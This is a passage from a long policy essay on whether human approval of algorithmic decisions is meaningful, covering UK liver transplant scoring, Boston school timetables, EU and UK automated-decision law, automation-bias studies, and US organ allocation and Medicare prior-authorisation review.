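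Patients have had even less influence. According to the agency's public record of its algorithms in June 2025, people could challenge the information used about them and ask for human intervention. Three months later, patient groups were still asking for an appeals process. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asked the agency to have the score's calculation peer reviewed and to publish it in a form patients could understand. It also asked for quality of life to count towards the score, which would change what the score measures.

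### A wrong forecast and a disputed aim

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet* (Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues, 2023), reported that adding liver cancer to the records of simulated patients with chronic liver disease reduced their chance of being offered a transplant. This happened because the score predicted that cancer would help them survive without one.

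Real patients with cancer had also done badly. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a pandemic suspension, the score rarely allocated them livers. They were 58 per cent more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. Even supporters of ranking by benefit should object to this, since a scheme can't direct livers to the patients who would gain most if it gets the effect of cancer backwards.

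According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the scheme's own monitors had raised concerns years earlier about how few offers cancer patients received, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group agreed to set up a group to examine updating the estimates. The score still relied on models from 2014, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* dates the new estimates to October 2022, almost three years after that decision and five months before the letter appeared. In May 2023 the agency made another correction, removing the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer.

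The same review records a simpler failure. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which affected how many patients appeared on the list for named offers. The agency removed the change after eight days, during which the computer was not running the rule that the advisory group had agreed.

Better estimates would do less to resolve the dispute about age. AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* quotes Palak Trivedi, a Birmingham liver specialist, telling the *Financial Times* that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients. Death rates also became more equal across age groups, and fewer people died early in their wait.

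The five-year limit probably contributed to the shift. British patients join the list only if doctors expect them to live for at least five years after a transplant, so over that period the score must separate them mainly by how soon they would die without one. A 25-year-old who could survive for several years with a failing liver would score poorly, and would get no credit for the forty years that a transplant might add later. This may be acceptable to someone who wants to equalise the risk of dying on the list, but not to someone who wants the most life from each liver.

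The agency's figures do not show whether the scheme has worked, even by its own standard. In the years before it began, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the annual figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly. Neither figure measures the years of life gained, which were the reason for choosing benefit as the criterion.

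### A change of aim

A formal review of the liver scheme has since proposed a different aim. According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 draft recommended a score based on need that included quality of life and other clinical factors. It also recommended that the new score not use age without adjustment, that people be able to calculate scores themselves, and that patients be able to appeal against their priority. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease usually diagnosed in early adulthood. PSC Support endorsed most of the recommendations, but warned that a score based on need would be fair only if it captured more than the risk of death.

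Until the new system had proved fair, the charity also wanted doctors to keep choosing who received livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. It called that discretion a lifeline for some of its members. Having two definitions of the best recipient had helped them, because a local doctor could still give a liver to a patient whom the national formula had passed over.

In November 2025 the agency's statisticians were still assessing the recommendations' likely effects, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*. The next month Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the *Lancet* letter. The liver policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked most adults by benefit.

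The agency also announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors, starting the following week. Under the old rules, children came behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The agency changed the rules after doctors and families protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults. They objected to the rules' effect on children, not to an error in a formula.

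### Boston's school timetable

A similar protest stopped a plan in Boston, where the scarce resources were school buses and convenient start times. In 2017 the city's school district adopted bus routes that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed with software. The new routes used 50 fewer buses and saved about $5 million a year. The district then asked the researchers to help choose when each school should start. One bus can serve several schools if their start times are far enough apart, so a better timetable could save millions more.

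Cutting costs was only one of the district's aims. Medical evidence suggests that early starts harm teenagers, who tend to fall asleep late, so the district wanted high schools to begin at 8 a.m. or later. It also wanted younger children to get home before late afternoon. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a policy along these lines, and the district published the new time for each school soon afterwards.

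The proposed timetable would have changed most schools' hours. The share of high-school pupils starting at 8 a.m. or later would have risen from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. To make this possible with the available buses, many primary schools would have started around 7:15 or 7:30 and finished in the early afternoon. Parents objected that they would have to wake small children before dawn in winter and pay for hours of extra childcare. Civil-rights groups warned that parents in low-paid jobs with fixed shifts would find it hardest to adapt. The superintendent withdrew the timetable before Christmas.

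*Optimizing schools' start time and bus routes* (2019), by the software's designers, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, argues that districts usually set start times by makeshift methods, which can be expensive, unfair and bad for pupils' health. The paper describes the software as letting a district explore the trade-offs between competing priorities and choose the times that best meet its community's needs. On this account, the district still chose its priorities, and the software showed what they implied.

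Boston's withdrawal of the new timetable does not show that the old one was better. The old timetable was not neutral, since it made most teenagers start early, and Boston had not reformed it for 30 years. The people who protest are also a poor sample of those affected. A parent about to lose a convenient 8:30 start has a strong reason to attend a meeting, while a teenager who would gain an hour's sleep may not even know about it.

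But the protest did reveal the disruption of changing timetables, which is easy to miss when comparing only the finished versions. Families had chosen jobs, childcare and sometimes schools to fit the existing hours, so even a family that preferred the new timetable in principle might have been unable to adapt by the next autumn. The district could have added a limit on disruption to the aims, for instance by allowing no school's hours to shift by more than 45 minutes in one year, and used the software to calculate how much of the saving would remain. Parents and officials could then have argued about the limit knowing how much it would reduce the saving.

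This was harder because the committee voted on general aims before most families knew what those aims meant for them. They found out only when the district published the list of schools. Any standing authorisation carries this risk. People can readily agree that teenagers need sleep without realising that they are also agreeing to a 7:15 start for six-year-olds. A trial timetable published before the vote would have shown families what the aims meant for them.

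### What public acceptance can show

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 members of the British public online for *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* About 69 per cent found it acceptable for AI to allocate livers, and 73 per cent said its use would not make them less likely to donate their own organs. Respondents valued accuracy, impartiality and consistency more than empathy or an explanation they could follow.

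The respondents agreed much less about what the AI should aim for. They were divided on whether it should learn from past decisions or follow objectives people had specified. They also wanted urgency, chance of survival and years of life gained all to count. In the example of the three patients, these considerations favour different patients, so a respondent could approve of all three considerations without saying who should get the liver.

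*Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) reports an experiment in which people read short descriptions of public decisions and rated how legitimate each one seemed. The descriptions varied in the importance of the decision, the data, the errors and whether a human oversaw the algorithm. Human involvement raised the ratings even when the decisions were likely to contain serious errors, and it raised them most where the stakes were high, as in healthcare and parole.

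Public acceptance can be a misleading guide, because an agency could make an unreliable system more acceptable by adding an official who approves its decisions, without improving any of them. The participants were rating appearances because they had only a short description, and most people know little more about real systems. Few Britons who approved of the liver scheme in 2018 could have known how its score would affect patients with cancer.

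A majority can also accept a rule that harms a minority. If most voters are over 45, a survey might find wide support for a score that puts younger patients last. Acceptance makes a rule legitimate only in Weber's sense, and does not give anyone the right to make a binding decision.

Acceptance still matters in practice because some allocation systems depend on voluntary help. About 2,000 people a year in the UK become organ donors after they die. If distrust of the algorithm reduced that number by 5 per cent, there would be about 100 fewer donors a year, and no ranking of the waiting list could make up for the lost organs. An agency therefore has good reason to find out what people will accept.

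### What can be measured and what must be chosen

Once someone has chosen the aims, much of the rest depends on evidence. An agency can check its survival forecasts against what happened to patients, and compare results for different groups. It can count buses and the minutes by which each school's hours would move. It can also calculate how much of one aim it would give up to serve another, and if it refuses to, it chooses without knowing the size of that trade-off. In the three-patient example, putting urgency first yields 4.2 fewer years of expected life than choosing B.

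Evidence cannot settle whether those 4.2 years are worth more than A's claim to be rescued first, whether to count five years or a whole lifetime, or how much disruption a family should bear so that other people's children can sleep longer. Quality of life involves both measurement and value judgements. Doctors could measure patients' pain and fatigue with a questionnaire, although the liver review found few validated tools for this. Somebody would still have to decide how many months of life a given amount of relief is worth.

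Occasionally one plan is at least as good as another on every aim anyone has put forward, and better on some. Calling it superior is then close to a statement of fact. Boston's new bus routes came near to this. Their designers reported that the district ran 50 fewer buses while maintaining the quality of service. The timetable, however, gave teenagers better hours by giving many younger children worse ones.

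With one liver and three patients, A, B and C, no plan can be best for everyone. Software could present the choice fairly by showing the best recipient under each aim, with the years of life gained and lost. If it shows only B, because B has the highest score, whoever chose the scoring method has already decided against A and C.

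## What makes a human approval a real decision

A transplant surgeon whose screen shows only patient B can accept or refuse the liver for B, but it is doubtful that the surgeon is deciding who gets it. This doubt matters to anyone who relies on human approval. Engin and colleagues need the approver to exercise judgement, and those who value approval as a safeguard need the approver to catch mistakes, but someone who merely signs does neither. Legislators and courts have had to distinguish deciding from signing because much of the law on automated decisions applies only if no human really took part.

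### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems under the Act include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating, and systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits and healthcare, score their credit or triage emergency patients. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, notes that overseers must be aware of a system's limitations and of automation bias. Where appropriate, they must also be able to disregard, override or stop its output. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

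The Act does not generally require anyone to approve each output. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A grid operator could therefore comply by letting software act while a trained engineer watches and can stop it. Software that only schedules repairs might fall outside Article 14, because a system that chooses which area gets a crew first is not obviously a safety component.

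These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The start date for AI built into products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

### When a score is the decision

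Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to significant decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing. A bank could try to avoid it by having an employee sign off whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA replied, in effect, that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

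*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) argues that a machine could easily have done the part of the lender's employee in this case. The employee appeared to make the final decision but considered no relevant factor except the score. A hospital that always followed a supplier's triage ranking would be in much the same position.

Excessive reliance is harder to identify, because a doctor who agrees with a program in 95 per cent of cases may have examined every patient and found the program right. In Durham, police officers kept the final decision on whether to offer a suspect rehabilitation but frequently followed the HART algorithm's risk category. The EDPS proposes a presumption for such cases: if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were acting autonomously. Getting this wrong can be expensive.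 *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

Data protection law can also leave out infrastructure decisions, because it covers only decisions about people that use their personal data. A transplant ranking qualifies, but the software in Mao and colleagues' simulation ranks power lines. The residents of Area 6 would therefore probably have no claim under Article 22, even if the supervisor had barely thought about the schedule.

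### British law after February 2026

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, and ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

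Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the Act's rights to challenge a solely automated decision do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result. (This is not the Huq who proposed a right to a well-calibrated decision.) Organisations therefore have a reason to describe their approvals as meaningful. If an organisation does so wrongly and nobody notices, the person affected cannot use those rights to challenge a decision that a machine effectively made.

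Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets a demanding test for human review. The reviewer must understand the system's logic and limitations, take the relevant data into account and have the authority to alter the decision. The review must happen before the decision takes effect, and reviewers must meet these criteria every time. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unreviewed. Designing the system does not count either, because designers act long before anyone knows whose case will come up.

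According to the ICO, when a business decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the others, the business has made the decision and the machine has only applied it. Advocates of standing authorisation could extend this reasoning to a utility that applies a simple published rule, but not to one that relies on a model's own assessment of each customer.

Even this guidance accepts some superficial reviews. In its example of adequate involvement, a manager looks at data from a clocking-in system and then warns an employee for lateness. The example doesn't require the manager to ask why the employee was late. Practice also seems to be uneven, since a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described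 the Commission's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could have looked at the file but never did.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected that kind of reasoning for automated decisions generally. "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", it wrote, in a passage quoted by Crick. The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view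 in the time they have. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. According to Privacy International, the government's deadline for replying has passed without any commitments.

### The duty to inquire

British public authorities also have an older duty, whether or not a human took part in the decision, to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock described this test in 1976, when the House of Lords ruled against the education secretary. The minister had ordered the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools, which it wanted to keep. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he had not found out whether it could manage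 without them.

Samiul Huq argues that when officials rely substantially on an AI recommendation, this duty should cover the system as well as the facts of the case. An official who approved a housing list would then need some reason to think the program was suitable and reliable. The question from *Tameside* also exposes a common mistake. A reviewer may ask whether a repair schedule looks sensible, when the utility's rule requires asking whether it leaves any area waiting too long.

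However, the duty to inquire is easy to satisfy. Later judgments mostly let the authority decide how far to inquire, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig questions whether that standard is sufficient where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Samiul Huq thinks it is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more central information about the system's reliability becomes to a rational decision. Even on Huq's view, a ministry with a respectable test report on file would probably win in court if the official who signed the approval had never opened the report.

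### What a wrong recommendation does to experts

Legal tests can establish that a reviewer was free to disagree, but finding out whether people use that freedom requires experiments. Experiments on automation bias have had discouraging results.

The EDPS cites *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated how suspicious each scan looked on a standard scale. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Even the most experienced radiologists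 got most of the misleading cases wrong, although they could see the scans and were completely free to disagree.

Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that included checking its output. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the others; the adjusted gap was 14 percentage points.

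Both experiments show how much a reviewer's judgement depends on the recommendation. They included far more errors than a good system would make, so they don't measure how many patients automation bias harms in practice. Reviewers could be even less suspicious when errors are rarer.

### Overrides that help and overrides that harm

Reviewers in a real service have sometimes done better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate, with a risk score to guide them. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's permission. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice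 when a number did not fit what they knew, as the officers who once checked Australian welfare files could.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average across all the judges would have hidden this minority and wrongly suggested that either all judges or none should have the power to override.

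Those judges were clearly making decisions, though often bad ones. This is a problem for the EDPS's definition of meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. By that definition, a judge who studied a file for an hour and reached a worse answer than the algorithm did not exercise meaningful oversight. The judge's decision would count as a human one under the British criteria, which cover authority, understanding and timing. That may be enough for Engin and colleagues, but anyone who wants approval to be a safeguard also needs the override to improve the result.

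### Do people and AI do better together?

Research had raised doubts about human oversight well before current models. Crick notes that Green's criticism of oversight rules drew on a review of 41 policies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, later pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Combinations of humans and AI usually beat people working alone, but on average they did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was small but statistically clear, at 0.23 standard deviations. It was concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks where people created something, such as a text, showed gains.

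The average combined two different effects. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI tended to improve on the people's results, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. A reviewer therefore seems likely to contribute less as models improve, unless the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

A newer trial with a language model partly fits this. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic cases to 70 clinicians, who averaged 75 per cent with ordinary reference materials. They averaged 85 per cent when a GPT-based system gave its opinion first, and 82 per cent when they recorded their own opinion before seeing the system's. In both arrangements, the system then summarised where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. The system alone scored 90 per cent, which was not significantly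 different from the score in either arrangement. Clinicians did better with the system's help, but the trial gave no evidence that their involvement improved on the system's own accuracy, which is what a safeguard is supposed to do.

The trial also found that clinicians who committed to an opinion before seeing the AI's were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's first, which is a reason for caution about this popular remedy. Recording an independent opinion is still useful because it lets an organisation see how often the recommendation changes people's minds and whether the change was for the better.

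Another popular remedy is to show reviewers more about the recommendation. The EDPS wants systems to give confidence scores and a clear rationale. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) reports that such information has not reliably improved joint performance, and Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from it either. An explanation from the system may help a reviewer spot an obvious mistake, but it cannot supply a fact the system never had, for example that forty nursing-home residents are sleeping in a school gymnasium.

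### How many real questions does the machine ask?

Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to describe a reviewer's power without testing anyone. They adapt the oracle machine, a program from the theory of computation that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version, the source is a person. They count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results, and the power to stop the machine does not make a question real.

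They then distinguish three arrangements. In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. In *endpoint action*, it asks one question, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. In *involved interaction*, it asks more than one, possibly without limit, and each answer can affect what it does next. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject is an example of trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes to choose from, that is endpoint action. If the driver helps decide when to leave, where to stop and what to avoid, and the planner recalculates each time, that is involved interaction.

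Mathematically, endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the machine turns the whole problem into a single question for the person. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, which allows several questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers. With the same person answering, involved interaction can solve more problems. It can also suit people better even when the two methods are formally equivalent. For example, answering twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance is equivalent to choosing from a list of just over a million options, but nobody could read the whole list.

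For a utility, involved interaction might mean that the software prompts the supervisor to say whether any building is in unusual use tonight, shows how each answer would change the schedule, and then has the supervisor enter how much extra cost is acceptable to shorten the longest blackout. The supervisor would then help set the schedule's aim. Each prompt also reveals something about how the software works.

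Rejecting an allocation plan still leaves the resource to be allocated. If a supervisor rejects an AI's proposed repair schedule and the utility has a tested fallback, the crews follow the fallback, so the supervisor has in effect chosen between two plans. Without a fallback, the crews wait in the depot, and the supervisor may have almost no real choice.

The classification describes how much influence a person could have, and a firm could satisfy it without giving anyone much influence. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could prompt a person with pointless questions, or with important ones whose answers it doesn't use. They argue from the mathematics that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, but no trial has compared it with the alternatives. More interaction also gives people more chances to get tired or make mistakes.

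For that reason they pair the classification with five kinds of failure: in the machine, in the workflow, at the interface, in the person, and in outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. The Notre-Dame fire of April 2019 involved most of these, although it did not involve AI. The cathedral's alarm displayed only a short message that did not give the fire's exact location. To avoid false alarms, French practice required a person to confirm a fire before anyone called the brigade. The employee on duty was on his third day and working unsupervised. He sent a guard to check, but the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and the employee then phoned his manager instead of the brigade. Nobody called the brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alert.

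Requiring a human to confirm the alarm before anything else happened made the outcome worse. Telling the employee where the fire was, or letting him call the fire brigade at once, would have helped more than replacing him with someone more careful.

### Blame without control

When such an arrangement fails, it is easy to blame the person who approved the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming that person protects the system, which can then stay in use with its faults.

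The first recorded death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving car shows how a human overseer can be held liable after the system gives almost no warning. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. Its sensors detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the collision, but nobody had programmed it to recognise a pedestrian away from a marked crossing. It spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, about the shortest time in which a person can react. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the operator faced all the criminal liability and Uber faced none.

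The operator and Uber both bore some responsibility. The operator had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and might have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching for 19 minutes with nothing else to do, and investigators criticised the company's safety culture.

Responsibility for a mistake becomes harder to divide between the reviewer and the program as the reviewer's role grows. When a reviewer only accepts or rejects a finished plan, investigators can say what the reviewer did. If the reviewer and the program have spent an hour responding to each other, it may be impossible to tell which of them caused the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between a person's influence and the ease of assigning responsibility unavoidable.

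British courts have faced a similar problem with workers who developed the cancer mesothelioma after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused, and Parliament then changed the law so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of them. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might treat failures of human oversight similarly. A patient harmed by a bad triage decision could then recover damages from the hospital or the supplier without proving which of them, or which doctor, had made the critical error. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and wants whoever can best prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

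Fear of blame also affects what reviewers do. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system in case it later proves right. A supervisor who approves a plan that fails can blame the software, but one who rejects a plan that would have worked has no such excuse. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that the AI Act requires someone who can override the system, while the systems penalise that person. Nevada's plan to investigate every referee who revised an AI-drafted ruling would have built such a penalty into the procedure.

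### Signs of a real decision

The legal tests and the experiments suggest five things that an organisation, or someone challenging its decisions, could look for. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar standard for scientific work, in which approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation.

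| Sign | What to measure | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes available per case, against minutes a careful check takes | The workload allows only a glance |
| Independent information | How often reviewers use evidence the system did not supply | Their answers change whenever the recommendation does |
| Competence | Share of deliberately planted bad plans that they catch | They catch few, or nobody has tested them |
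| Power to refuse | What happens after each refusal | The plan goes ahead anyway, or the reviewer suffers for it |
| Record of refusals | Number, reasons and later results | There are none, or they are no better than chance |

Time is the easiest condition to check. A reviewer who receives 60 plans in a six-hour shift has six minutes for each. If a careful check takes 15 minutes, the reviewer can properly examine only 24, and the signatures on the other 36 mean little. A heavy workload can keep even people whose whole job is to judge a machine's output from doing it properly. McClune cites a report that several contractors hired to grade the answers of OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to grade them.

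Testing competence takes more care. If a utility plants 20 bad schedules among the real ones and a supervisor catches 14, the supervisor's true success rate could be anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. The planted faults should also resemble the ones that matter. A supervisor may reliably spot a crew assigned to two places at once but never notice a nursing home listed as a school.

A record without refusals can also be informative. If 1 per cent of plans are bad and a reviewer catches half of them, we would expect about five refusals in 1,000 plans, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1 per cent. A thousand approvals without a refusal would therefore be strong evidence that fewer than 1 per cent of the plans are bad or that the reviewer catches fewer than half of the bad ones. Testing the reviewer with deliberately planted errors can help to show which explanation is right.

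A high number of refusals is weak evidence of good judgement. Most of the judges in Angelova and colleagues' study overrode recommendations often enough to look independent, but their overrides did no better than chance. To tell useful refusals from harmful ones, an organisation has to know what would have happened if the reviewer had said yes, and a refused plan leaves no results to examine. A utility could run the rejected schedule through a simulation after the storm. A hospital could ask a second doctor to judge the case without saying which choice was the program's and which was the first doctor's.

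## Organ offers and Medicare reviews, where people kept the last word

Two American health systems left the final decision to people, and human control went wrong in both. In organ transplantation, staff departed from the official ranking thousands of times a year without the authority to do so. In a Medicare pilot, a clinician must confirm every refusal, but the clinicians work for companies that earn money only from refusals.

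### How American staff came to skip the list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US transplant policy under federal supervision, publishes a ranking rule for each type of organ. The lung rule, for example, scores each patient out of 100. Urgency and expected survival after the transplant count for up to 25 points each. Children and people who once donated an organ can gain up to 25 points, and people whose biology makes a match harder to find can gain up to 15. The last 10 points depend on how easily the lungs can be brought to the patient.

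When a donor becomes available, a computer uses the rule to rank all compatible patients. Staff at a regional organ procurement organisation offer the organ to the first patient's transplant centre and work down the list until a centre accepts. Because the ranking comes from a rule-based algorithm that committees wrote, it is useful evidence of what people do with a ranking, but not of how well a learned model would rank patients.

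A kidney deteriorates while it is on ice, and centres often decline kidneys from older or sicker donors. Suppose centres have declined one for the first 40 patients on the waiting list. A coordinator then phones a hospital that often takes such kidneys and places it with the patient ranked 200th, without offering it to the 159 patients in between.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, describes how it identifies such cases in *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*. Staff enter a code when they bypass a patient. Some codes refer to an attempt to place the organ quickly, and one is "Other". In 2024, about 19 per cent of transplants from deceased donors used an organ that staff had allocated out of sequence, up from a few per cent at the start of the decade.

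### Does skipping patients save organs?

The usual defence of skipping ahead is that it prevents waste. If the coordinator could make ten offers an hour, reaching the 200th patient in order would take another 16 hours, by which time the kidney might be unusable. But even if each skipped patient had only a 1 per cent chance of accepting, independently of the others, there would be an 80 per cent chance that at least one would have accepted, so skipping them could save the kidney but still deny it to someone with a better claim.

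HRSA answers that the share of organs going unused has risen along with out-of-sequence allocation. This is evidence against the idea that skipping patients has solved the problem, but skipping may still save some organs. Procurement organisations have also been recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, which would increase both the number of unused organs and the temptation to skip patients. A better test would compare similar kidneys in regions where staff often skip patients and regions where they rarely do.

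The legal defence is weaker. Federal rules let a transplant centre use an organ for another suitable patient in an emergency, for instance if the intended recipient is too ill for surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) advised the network that this exception covers only transplant centres and does not authorise procurement organisations to make offers out of order. A centre may use the exception only if the organ would otherwise be wasted.

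So the coordinators had execution control but no authority to use it this way. They also changed the aim of the allocation. By phoning the hospital most likely to say yes, they ranked patients partly by how readily their hospitals accept difficult organs, a criterion no committee had approved. The skipped patients have little chance to object, because they may never learn that a kidney was available.

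In February 2025 HRSA directed the network to address out-of-sequence organ allocation, and the network drafted a plan. A public dashboard launched in August 2025 shows how often staff allocate organs this way. HRSA also planned to require staff to document a reason whenever they use the "Other" code. These measures make it easier to count departures from the sequence, but counting them doesn't identify which ones saved an organ.

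British doctors have an authorised route for some exceptions. A doctor who believes that the standard criteria fail a particular liver patient can take the case to the National Appeals Panel. Clinicians from other transplant centres consider the case before there is an organ to place, and the requesting doctor does not decide whether to grant the exception. Because doctors bring these cases, the panel does not give patients the appeals process that patient groups have asked for.

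A panel could not meet every time a kidney needed placing in the middle of the night, so the network could instead write the exception for hard-to-place kidneys into the rule. After a set number of refusals, staff might offer the kidney only to patients whose centres had recently accepted similar ones, still in ranked order. The rule would be a standing authorisation, and the coordinator would no longer choose the hospital.

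### A request under Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the government-run insurance for older and disabled Americans, rarely required approval before treatment. That changed in six states on 1 January 2026 with the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, and is due to run until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, chose a technology company for each state to review requests and encouraged the companies to use AI.

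One of the services is an epidural injection for back pain. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who drives two and a half hours to have one every quarter. In February he made the trip and learned that he now needed approval. He had to return about a month later for the injection, so he drove ten hours in all.

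A request like his goes through the following steps, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026):

1. The doctor sends the request and supporting records to the company. The doctor can also send them to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims, which forwards them.
2. The company checks that the patient, provider and service fall within the pilot. It can dismiss a request with missing or invalid details without considering whether the patient needs the treatment.
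3. Software and clinicians compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage criteria.
4. If the request meets the criteria, the company approves it for 120 days. If the company intends to refuse, a clinician must first review the case and confirm that it does not meet them.
5. The company normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery.

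After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway, wait for the contractor to deny the claim, and appeal.

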